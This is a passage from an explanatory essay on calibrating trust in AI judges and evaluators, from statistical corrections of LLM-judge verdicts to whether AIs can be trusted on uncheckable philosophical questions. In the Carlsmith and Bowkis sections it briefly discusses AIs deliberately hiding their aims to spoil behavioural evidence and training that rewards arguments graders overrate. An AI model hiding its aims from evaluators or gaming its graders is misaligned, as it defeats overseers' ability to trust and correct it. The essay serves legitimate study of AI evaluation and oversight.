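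Employees miss mistakes too, but the company still needs about 120 clean checks. If a check reveals only 80% of mistakes, it saves only $0.8pL$, so the threshold rises to 3.1%. This cancels out because the employee may have missed some mistakes, so 120 clean checks now show only that the error rate is below 3.1%.

### Correcting an average

The company may also want to know how good its chatbot is. This month the chatbot gave 10,000 answers and the judge passed 80% of them, but some of those verdicts were wrong. Employees could mark a random 400 answers and the company could ignore the judge altogether. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed how to use both sources. Their method takes the judge's average over all the cases and subtracts the average amount by which the judge was too generous in the human-labelled sample:

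$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(f(X_i)-Y_i\bigr)$$

Here $f$ is 1 if the judge passes an answer and 0 otherwise, and $Y$ is 1 if the employee finds the answer right and 0 otherwise. The first sum covers the $N = 10{,}000$ answers and the second covers the $n = 400$. Suppose the employees' results are as follows.

| | Judge passed | Judge failed | Total |
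|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 280 | 8 | 288 |
| Wrong | 40 | 72 | 112 |
| Total | 320 | 80 | 400 |

The judge wrongly passed 40 answers and wrongly failed 8, so it overstated the chatbot's success by 32 answers in 400, or 8 percentage points. The corrected rate is 80% minus 8 points, or 72%. Its 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{s^2_{f-Y}}{n}+\frac{s^2_f}{N}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.1136}{400}+\frac{0.16}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.034$$

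or 3.4 points. The first term comes from estimating the judge's errors with only 400 answers, and the second, which is much smaller, from the judge's own average.

The human labels alone also give 72%, since 288 of the 400 answers were right, but with a margin of 4.4 points. To reduce the margin to 3.4 points without the judge, the employees would have to mark about 670 answers. The two estimates agree only because the judge passed 80% of answers both in the sample and overall. If it had passed 84% of the sample, with the same numbers of mistakes, the human labels alone would have given 76%. The corrected rate would still have been 72%, because the judge passed only 80% of the full 10,000, which suggests that the sample happened to contain a higher share of good answers than the full set.

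Using a model's predictions can reduce the number of human labels needed, by an amount that depends on the quality of the predictions. To show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, Angelopoulos and colleagues needed 189 human-labelled images when they also used a computer model's predictions, and 449 when they didn't. When they estimated deforestation in the Amazon by treating a model's predictions as correct, they got a narrow range that did not include the true figure.

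A bad judge can make the basic method worse than ignoring the judge. If the company's judge passed answers by flipping a coin, the margin would be about 6.7 points, compared with 4.4 if the judge were ignored. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) analyses a tuned version, called PPI++, that multiplies the judge's contribution by a number $\lambda$ chosen to make the margin as small as possible. For the company's actual judge, $\lambda$ would be about 0.75 and the margin 3.2 points. For the coin-flipping judge, $\lambda$ would be near zero, so the estimate would depend almost entirely on the human labels.

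Even a good AI judge doesn't remove the need for human labels. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) cites a finding that when a judge is only as accurate as the model it evaluates, corrections to its verdicts can at most halve the number of human labels needed. This limit is most likely to apply to the newest models, because there may be no judge more accurate than they are.

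### Why a good average doesn't vouch for a single verdict

The company can work out from the corrected rate how many of its answers were right, but not which ones. Of the 320 answers the judge passed in the sample, 40 were wrong, or 12.5%, which is five times the threshold. Sending a passed answer unchecked would cost $25 on average, while checking it costs $5. The company should therefore check every passed answer, even though the same 400 labels gave it a trustworthy average.

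The correction depends only on the difference between the number of answers the judge wrongly passed and the number it wrongly failed. If the judge had wrongly failed 40 answers as well as wrongly passing 40, its average would have needed no correction, even though it would have misjudged a fifth of the answers.

A wrongly failed answer leads only to an unnecessary rewrite, so the company can tolerate a much higher error rate among failures than among passes. The judge's overall accuracy of 88% doesn't help much to decide whether to rely on either verdict.

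### Sending uncertain cases to people

The company could check fewer answers if it knew which passes were risky. Suppose the judge gives a confidence level with each verdict. Of the 320 passes, 200 are high-confidence, with one wrong, and 120 are low-confidence, with 39 wrong. The upper bound on the error rate among the high-confidence passes is about 2.4%, just below the threshold, so the company can send those answers unchecked and have employees check the rest.

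Over the month, the judge passed about 8,000 answers, 5,000 of them confidently. Checking all 8,000 would cost $40,000, and checking none would lose about $200,000. Checking only the 3,000 it passed less confidently would cost $15,000, and the 25 or so mistakes among the 5,000 confident passes would cost another $5,000.

This calculation is too favourable if the company chose the line between confident and hesitant verdicts after seeing where the mistakes fell. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) describes a procedure that avoids this problem. It starts with a very high confidence threshold and uses human-labelled cases to calculate an upper bound on how often the judge's verdicts above that threshold disagree with people's. It then lowers the threshold step by step and stops before the bound exceeds the chosen limit. Cases below the final threshold go to a stronger judge or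 get no automatic verdict.

Jung and colleagues tested this on pairs of summaries, with 500 labelled cases and a target of 90% agreement with the majority of human raters. The accepted verdicts met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random divisions of the data, slightly more than the 90% the method guaranteed. The method accepted verdicts on 55.7% of the cases. Accepting GPT-4-turbo's verdict whenever its confidence was at least 90% covered 89.6% of the cases but met the target in only 42% of the divisions.

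The simple approach failed because the judge was overconfident. A calibrated judge is right 90% of the time when it gives verdicts with 90% confidence. On chat answers, GPT-4-turbo agreed with people 72.4% of the time, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by about 22 points on average. Jung and colleagues reduced the gap to 9.5 points by showing the model examples of individual raters' preferences, having it imitate five raters in turn, and averaging the results. The models tested date from 2024, and newer ones may be better calibrated, but the company would have to test that on its own answers.

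The procedure works even if the judge's confidence is uncalibrated, as long as it is generally higher for verdicts that are more often right, because the labelled cases show the error rate at each level of confidence. However, those cases have to come from the domain where the judge is used. If the company raises its prices and the judge still has the old ones, it will confidently pass answers that quote the old prices. The old labelled cases won't reveal this error, and employees won't catch it if they see only the low-confidence passes. The company therefore needs to keep checking a few randomly chosen high-confidence passes.

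### Can anyone establish trust without labels?

All of these methods need someone to supply the correct answers. In *Algorithmically Establishing Trust in Evaluators*, de Wynter (2026) proposes a method that doesn't, called the No-Data Algorithm. It borrows an idea from cryptography, where one party can prove it knows a secret by answering challenges without revealing the secret.

The method requires a rubric, or list of yes-or-no criteria, and assumes that some rule for combining the criteria gives the right label. In one experiment the cases are strings of zeros and ones, the criteria include whether a string has an even number of ones, and the right label is the majority result of three criteria. For each case:

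1. The evaluator gives a label and produces a second case that is supposed to be similar to the first.
2. A verifier randomly chooses one of two challenges. One tests whether the parts of the two cases match on every criterion, and the other tests whether the criteria give the same results for the two cases as wholes.
3. If the evaluator passes, they repeat the process for a fixed number of rounds. If it fails once, the case counts as a failure.

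De Wynter measures trust in an evaluator by its success rate, the share of cases on which it passes every round. De Wynter argues that an evaluator that doesn't know the right label can prepare for only one of the challenges and has at most a 1/4 chance of passing each round, or 1/64 for three rounds. The 1/4 is hard to justify, because an evaluator that has prepared for one of two equally likely challenges will face that challenge half the time. Its chance of passing three rounds would then be 1/8.

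More seriously, neither challenge compares the label with anything. An evaluator might judge each of the three criteria correctly but require a string to meet all of them, when two are enough. It could produce a matching string each time, pass every challenge, and still give wrong labels. The proof rules this out by assuming that an evaluator that can pass both challenges knows the right labels. The accuracy theorem also assumes that the evaluator bluffs on exactly the cases it mislabels, which is close to what the user wanted to find out.

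In the experiments, someone without the correct labels would have chosen the less accurate evaluator, because it passed more of the challenges. On strings that followed the rubric it had learned, a decision tree passed the challenges on 100% of cases but labelled only 62.2% correctly. OpenAI's o3-mini passed on 81.3% and labelled 99.8% correctly.

A low success rate was more informative. When the strings followed a different rubric from the one the evaluators had learned, the decision tree's success rate fell to 4.8% and o3-mini's to 28%, and both were much less accurate than o3-mini had been before. In a more realistic test, GPT-4.1 judged chatbot answers in West Frisian, a language with very little labelled data. Its success rate was about 87%, compared with about 35% for a model with no known proficiency in the language. The method can therefore expose some evaluators that don't understand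 the task, much as swapping the order of two answers can.

But de Wynter had first used labelled answers to choose the prompts for the West Frisian test, including the verifier's. GPT-4.1 was also both evaluator and verifier. One criterion was that the answer "must be correct", so the verifier had to be able to identify correct answers. De Wynter acknowledges that the algorithm "measures what it is told to measure", and that any trust it establishes is relative to the user's rubric. A company that needs an error rate below 2.5% can't establish that from a success rate, and will still have to pay for its 120 checks.

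### When does a record expire?

A track record describes one judge, using one prompt, on one population of cases. The easiest change to deal with is a new version of the judge. As Fiedler (2026) points out in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, the company can run the new judge on the 400 answers its employees have already marked, without paying for more labels. Some verdicts may change even if the judge hasn't. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini reversed 8% of its verdicts at a setting that makes its output more random.

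A new prompt requires the same test, even if its writer meant it as an improvement. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) studied prompts designed to stop judges from preferring worse answers that contain citations. Claude picked the better, plain answer 89 percentage points less often with the strictest prompt than with the original, and GPT-5.5 picked it 98 points less often. Strict prompts can push judges into declaring ties, so a company that counted only how often the worse answer won would have thought the prompt had worked.

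If the cases change, the old labels may no longer be enough, though the company can correct for some changes. If questions about refunds become twice as common, it can give the refund questions in its old sample more weight, provided that the judge and the right answers to such questions haven't changed. Angelopoulos and colleagues adapt their method to shifts of this kind, and to shifts in which only the share of right answers changes. Reweighting can't help with a type of question that wasn't in the sample.

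Replacing the chatbot changes the cases too, since the judge now sees a different model's answers. It is tempting to keep the judge's old error rates. In the company's sample, the judge passed 97.2% of right answers and 35.7% of wrong ones. If it passes a share $p$ of a new chatbot's answers, and those two rates still hold, the share that are right is

$$\theta = \frac{p-0.357}{0.972-0.357}$$

With $p = 0.80$, this gives 72% again. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that a correction like this can remain valid when the cases change if the judge meets an assumption that Fiedler describes as its verdicts depending only on whether an answer is right. Suppose instead that the new chatbot is no more accurate but writes more persuasively, so the judge passes 60% of its wrong answers. The judge will then pass 86.8% of the chatbot's answers overall. The formula will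 give an accuracy of 83%, and the company will think that the chatbot has improved by 11 percentage points.

Fiedler found a worse real case. Two language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered biology questions with known answers, and Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. The judge passed Qwen's right answers 38 points more often than its wrong ones, but Gemma's only 9 points more often. When Fiedler corrected the verdicts using one set of error rates for both models, Gemma appeared to be 33 points worse, with a 95% range of 19 to 49 points. PPI++, with separate labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 15 points, and its range still excluded the true difference. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model, and making weaker claims when those rates differ or when the judge passes right answers barely more often than wrong ones.

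A correction for a known bias can also stop working when the judge is used on different material. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* describes a correction for judges that favour length. It helped on a benchmark where people's verdicts didn't share that preference. On a set of summaries where longer ones were better, it reduced the share of the best summaries that the judge identified from 52% to 43%.

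A new use can make a record inadequate even if the judge and the cases stay the same. If the company starts using the judge for questions on which a mistake costs $2,000, the threshold falls to 0.25%, and 120 clean checks no longer justify skipping any. If it trains the chatbot to score well with the judge, it will be selecting for answers that the judge overrates, so it needs to check a new sample of answers from the trained chatbot.

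The company won't notice every change, because a model provider may update the judge without announcing it and customers may start asking about something new. A small amount of continuous checking protects against this. Suppose employees check 100 of the 5,000 confident passes each month, at a cost of $500, and the company goes back to checking everything if they find three or more mistakes. At the original error rate of 0.5%, they would find that many by chance in about 1.4% of months. If the error rate rose to 5%, which would cost about $50,000 a month, the company would have about an 88% chance of detecting the increase in the first month.

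## Can success on checkable questions justify trust on uncheckable ones?

The company can run its 120 checks because an employee can look up a customer's bill. There is no similar way to check whether it is wrong to experiment on pigs, or whether time really passes. Anyone who wants an AI system's verdict on such a question has to rely on its successes with other questions.

In July 2026 Bentham's Bulldog argued that success on checkable questions could be enough to justify trust on uncheckable ones. The essay puts the odds at about 60% that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions, and says that AIs that fall short would probably still get closer to them than humans do.

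### What humans know without checking

One argument in the essay by Bentham's Bulldog is an analogy with human beings. Nobody had more descendants because they were right about the nature of time, so natural selection did not favour philosophical knowledge as such. Yet people seem to know many things that they can't verify. They seem to know that stars go on existing after they recede beyond the visible universe, that the universe is billions of years old rather than five minutes old with false signs of age, and that no leprechaun appeared in the bedroom two minutes ago and then vanished. They also seem to know harder things, such as that logical positivism is false, though some serious philosophers once believed it. If evolution produced this knowledge as a by-product of general intelligence, developers who aim at philosophical competence more directly should be able to do better.

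The first premise of this argument is that people have philosophical knowledge, which nobody can check. Bentham's Bulldog claims to know the answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem, and invites readers who disagree to substitute an example of their own. Experimenters put a woman to sleep and toss a coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and make her forget any earlier waking. When she wakes, what probability should she give to heads? Some philosophers answer a half and others a third. If they were evenly split, half would be wrong whichever answer was right, and evolved philosophical ability would have done no better than chance on this question. Readers who choose examples from their own convictions will never list a failure of this kind, much as Roxanne never recorded an error by her petrol gauge because she checked it only against its own readings.

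Vavova would let people use philosophical beliefs they have no particular reason to doubt. So for someone who is confident that logical positivism is false, the analogy shows that a process can reach philosophical truth without having been selected for it. This makes competent AI philosophers more plausible, but it doesn't show how often a particular AI would be right.

In the easier examples, success on checkable questions does justify belief about an uncheckable one, because we know why we can't check and we know that the reason doesn't affect the answer. In the comments on Forethought's site, one reader pointed out that people are confident about the distant stars because of physics, which rests on a great deal of observation. According to physics, the edge of the visible universe depends only on how fast things move away from us and how fast light travels, so a star just beyond the edge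 is no different from one just inside it.

The reader thinks that ethics works the same way, and that moral progress also comes from experience. Experience does matter, since evidence that pigs feel pain counts against experimenting on them. But it counts only if their pain matters morally, and no observation has established that in the way observations established the speed of light. People have not compared their verdicts with the facts on any moral questions "just inside the edge".

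Bentham's Bulldog also considers whether an AI that can't feel pain might fail to see why pain is bad. One reply is that AIs learn from human writing and will probably pick up human intuitions, as current models seem to have done. That is reasonable, but an AI that copies our intuitions will copy the mistaken ones too. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that careful reasoning may only make a set of beliefs consistent, in which case an extremely intelligent AI with the wrong starting points would remain wrong.

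### Shulman's contest between ways of reasoning

Carl Shulman proposes using experiments to find a good way of reasoning. As Bentham's Bulldog describes the proposal, competing AIs would follow different "epistemic constitutions", or sets of rules for forming beliefs. One might give more weight to intuitions about particular cases, and another to simple general principles. Developers would compare the AIs on mathematics, the physical sciences and forecasting, then trust the winner on questions whose answers nobody can check.

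Shulman described the idea in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. His examples of rules include stating a hypothesis before seeing the data, and asking whether you would accept an argument if the political sides were reversed. He thinks such rules can make a large difference. He says that only about half the studies in prestigious journals may replicate, but that findings hold up far better when a journal commits to publishing a study before the results are known.

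He wants the set of rules to be as small and simple as possible, because a long enough rule book could simply contain the answers to the test. A short calculation supports him. Suppose developers try $K$ sets of rules on $n$ independent questions and choose one that makes no errors. A set whose true error rate is above $\epsilon$ has a chance of at most $e^{-\epsilon n}$ of getting every question right, so the chance that any such set does so is at most $Ke^{-\epsilon n}$. Setting this to 5% gives

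$$\epsilon = \frac{\ln K + 3}{n}$$

With one set of rules, this is the rule of three. With 1,000 sets and 1,000 questions, the upper bound on the chosen set's error rate is only about 1%. But if the developers can choose any set of rules that fits into 10,000 bits, or about 1,250 characters of plain text, there are $2^{10{,}000}$ possible sets, and they would need nearly 140,000 questions to get the bound down to 5%.

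However, a reasoner that follows a short set of rules can still be complex. "Trust your intuitions" is three words, but the intuitions would come from a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers. Shulman suggests using a method from the AI company Anthropic, in which a model judges which of two answers better follows a written principle. That model is another learned evaluator. The contest would test the rules and the models together, and only on the kinds of question it included.

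The best way to reason may also differ between the two kinds of question, as Bentham's Bulldog concedes. Perhaps success on checkable questions mostly comes from finding simple theories that fit the data, while ethics requires starting with the right intuitions. Suppose two constitutions both strongly favour simplicity in physics and do well there. In ethics, one still favours simplicity, so it prefers a single principle, such as maximising pleasure, to a list of separate duties. The other defers to intuition about moral cases. The two would get identical scores in physics but could disagree about almost everything in ethics. Physics scores therefore can't favour one over the other, just as no number of mathematics problems could change the odds of hypotheses A and B about the chat judge.

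Developers could look for such conflicts by comparing answers to the philosophical questions under all the constitutions that score about equally well, much as the funder could compare judges that differ only in their random seed. Bentham's Bulldog suggests combining the answers from the best few, so that one constitution's quirks don't determine the result. This helps if their mistakes tend to cancel out, but not if they all favour simplicity too much.

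The essay's main defence is that the plan gets about as close to assurance as anyone can. A reader objected that people can do more than extrapolate from a score. They can try to adjust for any relevant differences between the two domains, and they can ask whether the AIs' rules of reasoning are plausible in their own right. A reply in the same discussion proposed testing the AIs on philosophical cases where people are confident of the answer. This would eliminate an AI that saw nothing wrong with torture, and it would be foolish to skip it. But the test relies on human philosophical judgment, so it would also eliminate an AI that was right about a case where people are confidently mistaken.

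Shulman expects that extending well-tested rules to hard topics will work better than what people do now, and probably much better. This claim is more modest than "trust the winner", and it is harder to dismiss because human philosophers' reasoning has also been checked mostly on other subjects.

He also observes that moral disputes often include factual claims. People who opposed letting women into various professions predicted that society would suffer, and they were wrong. An AI with an excellent forecasting record could expose a false prediction like this, even if it had no special insight into ethics. How far this would settle moral disputes depends on how much people still disagree once they accept the same facts.

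The most demanding test in the interview is whether an AI that knew only what people knew in 1900 could forecast quantum mechanics or modern AI. It might well fail, so a success would be impressive. Shulman acknowledges that there aren't many independent questions like this, because so much of the world is connected. Correcting an AI on quantum mechanics, for example, also teaches it something about nuclear weapons. There is only one history of physics to test against, whereas the romantic lives of 100 million people would provide many separate cases. Even if historians found 20 unrelated discoveries and the AI forecast all of them, the upper bound on its error rate would be about 14%.

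### The escalating ladder

Bentham's Bulldog offers a second plan, in which human philosophers grade AIs on the quality of their philosophy and developers train the AIs to improve. Once the AIs are somewhat better than their human graders, they grade the next generation, which grades the one after that. At each stage, the graders assess how good the reasoning is, not whether they agree with its conclusion.

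This "escalating ladder" requires graders to recognise better philosophy than they can produce. The essay's example is Derek Parfit, whose work many philosophers can recognise as excellent although they could not have written it. A reader replied that it isn't at all obvious that recognising good philosophy is easier than doing it. This varies by subject. A mathematics student can often check a proof that she could never have found. In chess, deciding whether a move is the best available is about as hard as finding it, but a weak player can still tell that her opponent is stronger because she keeps losing. Philosophy has no comparable test, and an argument may look sound for decades before somebody finds the flaw.

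Mistakes could also accumulate from stage to stage. Suppose the graders at each stage have a 95% chance of choosing an AI that is a better philosopher than they are, and that the stages are independent. The chance of getting through ten stages without a mistake is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. An AI chosen by mistake would grade its successors, and might prefer those that shared its faults. A later generation might notice and correct this, but human philosophers probably couldn't tell whether it had, because the plan is meant to produce work far above their level.

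Training AIs to earn high grades also applies optimisation pressure, so it will favour arguments that the graders overrate. A grader who tries to ignore an argument's conclusion may still be impressed by elegant prose or a familiar style of argument.

Bentham's Bulldog admits that skill may not lead to truth. An ideal follower of Kant, who held that some duties bind us whatever the consequences, might be neither better nor worse at philosophy than an ideal utilitarian. In that case the ladder would produce increasingly brilliant advocates of both views. Bentham's Bulldog thinks it is far from obvious that this would happen, since anyone who becomes competent enough at biology can see that the theory of evolution is true. But biologists had fossils, breeding experiments and eventually DNA, any of which could have contradicted the theory.

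Something like the first stage is already under way. The *AI Philosophy Competition*, funded by Forethought, accepts up to three essays from each entrant, written mainly by AI and each accompanied by a report on how it was produced. David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves and other philosophers will judge them. The deadline is 31 October 2026, and the organisers expect to announce the results at the end of January. The competition should show whether AI can write philosophy that experts admire, but not whether the winning conclusions are true. Each essay may also be the best of hundreds of attempts.

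### Judging the work or judging the worker

Both plans ask people to trust an answer because of where it came from. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith distinguishes this from judging the answer itself. A reader who judges a string theory textbook by working through its arguments is doing output-focused evaluation. If she instead considers the authors' reputations and other physicists' reviews, she is doing process-focused evaluation.

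People usually judge an answer by both its content and what they believe about its author. In Carlsmith's example, a detective believes Bob's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because he doubts that Bob could invent such a story. If Bob were superintelligent, the same alibi would be much weaker evidence. Similarly, a review that catches a programmer's honest mistakes may miss bugs she is trying to hide. A convincing answer is therefore weaker evidence when its author could have made a false one equally convincing.

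Carlsmith writes about alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. He wants AIs to do this research as well as the best human experts, and asks how anyone could tell whether the AIs' work was good. To answer this, he distinguishes three kinds of research by how each can be evaluated.

- *Number-go-up research* aims to improve a precise measurement, such as how well a model predicts text.
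- *Normal science* involves judgment about experiments and their interpretation, but new data and formal proofs can show that a researcher is wrong. Carlsmith includes mathematics here.
- *Conceptual research* has neither kind of check at the time people need to evaluate it, so they have to rely on thinking and arguing. His main examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debates.

The classification depends on how people can check a result, not on how much insight it required. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual achievement, but Carlsmith counts it as normal science because physicists could test its predictions. He thinks people have evaluated normal science well but have done rather poorly with conceptual research, where experts still disagree.

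Carlsmith proposes automating the experimental part of alignment research first, then using it to study how AIs generalise. For example, suppose people can evaluate physics problems of difficulty 1 and 2 but not 3. They could train an AI on level 1 and test it on level 2. If it did well, they would have some evidence about how it would do on level 3 after training on the levels they can evaluate. Researchers could run huge numbers of these experiments, because they can observe a model in thousands of different situations far faster than a psychologist can study people. They could also examine the model's internal workings. Carlsmith warns that an AI deliberately hiding its aims could spoil the behavioural evidence, so researchers would need to rule that out.

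This improves on Shulman's contest because it tests the step from one domain to another. Each successful transfer counts as one observation, however many questions it involves. If an AI succeeded in all of 60 independent transfers, the rule of three would put its failure rate on further transfers of that sort below 5%. But that bound would apply only to transfers into domains where people know the answers, because they couldn't have counted any of the 60 as a success without knowing the answers.

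Whether it matters that people can't check the new domain depends on why they can't. Nobody can yet check a forecast about 2050, but researchers can test the same AI's forecasts about years that have already passed. Forecasting further ahead may be harder, but researchers can study how accuracy falls as forecasts get longer. They can't test ethical judgments this way, because the passage of time doesn't reveal the answers to ethical questions.

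### Extending human concepts

Some philosophical questions may have no answer for a good reasoner to find. Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* describes much of philosophy as working out how to apply familiar concepts to unfamiliar cases. People learn what "honest" or "wrong" means from a limited range of examples. In a new case, they compare their intuitions with general principles and adjust both until they fit. A trained model faces a similar problem with cases unlike those in its training.

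Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but is writing in a personal capacity, asks whether it is morally acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. People could extend their existing moral practices to this case in several ways, and there may be no fact about which is correct. They might still care a great deal that an AI extends those practices in the way they would endorse after reflection. He therefore calls the goal "human-like" rather than "correct" philosophy. He accepts that people may reflect in different ways, which leaves open whose philosophy an AI should follow.

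If he is right, Shulman's contest may test for the wrong thing. Physics selects for ways of reasoning that any intelligent species might converge on. An AI could be the best physicist in the world and still extend the concept of honesty in a way that people would reject. Carlsmith thinks very advanced AIs would probably be able to do human-like philosophy, since they would understand human reasoning better than humans do. He is more worried about whether they would be disposed to do it. Tests on checkable questions measure ability, and provide much less evidence about which way of reasoning an AI will use when nobody can check the answer.

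Bentham's Bulldog is more optimistic about the same possibility. If moral facts depend on what people would value under ideal conditions, they should be easier for an AI to discover, because what people would value in other circumstances is verifiable. This is partly true. Researchers could ask an AI to predict how a group's views will change after a month of reading and discussion, then check the prediction. But this would test only the beginning of the process, since no one can observe a person who has considered every argument. Carlsmith also thinks we don't understand our own method of reflection very well.

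His most urgent example is manipulation. An advanced AI might be able to predict how a person will respond to different phrasings of a question. If one phrasing will lead her to say yes and another to say no, the AI can't avoid the problem by asking which she prefers, because the way it asks will influence her answer. It has to extend the human concept of manipulation to a situation that people have rarely faced.

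Carlsmith does not think every philosophical mistake is a disaster. People make such mistakes all the time, and seeing that an AI shouldn't kill everyone doesn't take sophisticated philosophy. Where people can understand a difficult case and have time to consider it, the AI can often just ask them.

### When the real task can't be marked

Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, are less confident that studying generalisation can solve the problem. They distinguish the true task, which people want an AI to do, from a training proxy, a related task that is easier to train for. In their example, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, and the proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty tests.

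Predicting the results of existing tests looks similar to designing good new ones, and a model that learns to predict them may learn a lot about why models behave as they do. But suppose the existing tests are flawed and mostly detect whether a model sounds hesitant. An AI could predict their results perfectly by learning about hesitation, then design more experiments with the same flaw. Someone has to evaluate its experiments to find out whether its skill carries over to designing them, and if people could do that reliably, they would not have needed prediction as a proxy.

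Bowkis and colleagues focus on what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. A task is fuzzy if it has no clear criteria for success, and hard to supervise if human judgment about it is systematically flawed. Recognising a bus in a photograph is fuzzy but easy to supervise, because people are good at it even though they can't state the rule they use.

This distinction weakens one popular reason for optimism. Models trained heavily on mathematics and programming have also become good writers, which might suggest that skill spreads from checkable work to everything else. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can recognise good writing fairly reliably, so developers were able to train models on similar tasks directly. The improvement in writing is therefore weak evidence that skill will spread to tasks where human feedback is unreliable.

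Bowkis and colleagues see two ways forward, though they think both are still open problems. Researchers could develop a theory of generalisation good enough to predict when skill will transfer, much as people who understand mercury know where to trust a thermometer. Or they could improve people's ability to evaluate the true task, perhaps by breaking it into smaller questions or having AIs argue opposite sides. But the smaller questions may themselves need judgment, such as how relevant an experiment on one model is to another.

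Carlsmith would accept much of this, since he also treats conceptual research as the hard part. The disagreement is mostly about how far experimental results can be extended. Carlsmith hopes that a vast number of observed transfers will make the remaining step small. Bowkis and colleagues stress that nobody has observed that step and that its consequences might be catastrophic.

Scientists have often recovered from bad judgment by trying again. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the ether, a substance supposed to carry light, until the Michelson-Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon it. Being wrong for a few decades did little harm, but a company that releases a dangerous AI because of a mistaken safety assessment may not get the chance to correct it.

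### Ten evaluators who agree

Bentham's Bulldog repeatedly appeals to convergence. If AIs that came from different ladders, or that follow different constitutions, reach the same answer, that should be evidence that they are tracking the truth. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely the AIs would be to agree if they were wrong. For example, ten AIs trained on everything Europeans wrote before 1500 would probably agree that the sun goes round the earth.

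To see how much ten opinions are worth, suppose that each of $n$ evaluators gives a score whose error has variance $\sigma^2$, and that the errors of any two have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the error in their average score is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl(1+(n-1)\rho\bigr)$$

If $n$ evaluators make independent errors, each with variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of their average error is $\sigma^2/n$. When their errors are correlated, the formula for reworded versions of a test problem gives the equivalent number of independent evaluators. Ten evaluators with a correlation of $\rho = 0.5$ are equivalent to $10/(1+9\times0.5)$, or about 1.8, independent ones. Adding more evaluators hardly helps, because the equivalent number can't exceed $1/\rho$, which is 2 here.

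Real LLM judges do have correlated errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 among nine of them, making the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were right on 29% of the items and all wrong on 5.1%, or 51 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of items they all missed would have been less than one. A shared bias toward answering "contradiction" accounted for 51% of the mistakes on these items, although that label was correct for only 16.5% of items in the test.

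*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a somewhat lower correlation, about 0.2, and its ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones. Using different model families, prompt styles or training seeds did not remove the shared errors. This suggests that giving similar AIs different constitutions may not make their opinions independent.

Unanimous agreement can be worth even less than these figures suggest. Suppose ten judges each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, and neither answer is more likely beforehand. If their errors were independent, the odds that a unanimous verdict was right would be about a million to one. But if all ten repeat the same opinion on half the questions, with that opinion right 80% of the time, and judge independently on the other half, the correlation between any two judges' errors is 0.5. They are then unanimously right with probability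 $0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.8^{10}$, or about 0.454, and unanimously wrong with probability almost exactly 0.1. The odds that a unanimous verdict is right are about 4.5 to 1, compared with 4 to 1 for a single judge's verdict.

The pattern of errors therefore matters as well as their average correlation. Nobody can measure either in philosophy, because that requires knowing the right answers. A correlation measured on mathematics may not hold in philosophy, since AIs that make unrelated mistakes in algebra may all have absorbed the same moral assumptions.

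Bowkis and colleagues raise this problem for safety research. Suppose AIs write ten papers, each with evidence that a new model isn't hiding its aims, and all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave. A reader who treats the papers as independent will be very confident that the model is safe, but if the theory is false, all ten may be wrong. This can happen even if no paper contains an experimental mistake or overstates its own certainty. Some shared assumptions, such as a common measuring technique, are easy to spot. Others may come from the AIs' training or from biases that all the human reviewers also have.

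Agreement is better evidence when the parties had reasons to disagree. Scientists of different faiths all concluded that dinosaurs lived millions of years ago, and Shulman compares them to AIs that different political and religious groups have trained to predict events. The scientists' agreement is impressive because their religions had incompatible creation stories and the rocks could have supported any of them. He also suggests giving an AI an incentive to deceive while it tries to follow the rules of good reasoning. If the rules still prevented it from defending falsehoods, people would have more reason to trust the rules. But people could be certain that a claim was false only on questions they had already settled.

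### Partial checks

Researchers can still imitate uncheckable questions by using ones whose answers are known to someone but hidden from the people being tested. Bowkis and colleagues propose using tasks that experts can judge and laymen can't. Carlsmith suggests a similar experiment in string theory. Researchers would keep some recent results out of an AI's training data, then ask physicists who don't know the field to work them out with the AI's help. The physicists might question the AI closely, divide the problem into parts, or listen to two AIs argue. String theorists would then check the physicists' answers.

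If the physicists did well, this would show that people can sometimes get reliable answers from an AI on a subject they can't judge themselves. Failure would also be informative, and Carlsmith thinks it is quite possible in extreme cases. For example, he doubts that a huge team of untrained online workers could evaluate new work in string theory, even with AIs debating it for them.

The main limitation is that the experiment uses expert answers as a proxy for the truth. It tests whether a method can close the gap between laymen and experts. On questions that even experts can't answer reliably, the remaining gap is between the best experts and the right answer, and it may be a different kind of gap. A layman usually lacks knowledge that other people have, which an AI can supply or point to. But on an open question in ethics, the best philosophers may share a false assumption that no existing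 book corrects.

Philosophy allows some narrower tests. Carlsmith notes that philosophers often agree about whether an objection is forceful or an argument is new, even when they disagree about the conclusion. He suggests that researchers insert subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments, find people who can't detect them, and see whether an AI helps them do so. This test doesn't require knowing whether the original conclusion was true. It covers only the kinds of mistake that researchers think to insert, but an AI that missed most of them would clearly not deserve much trust.

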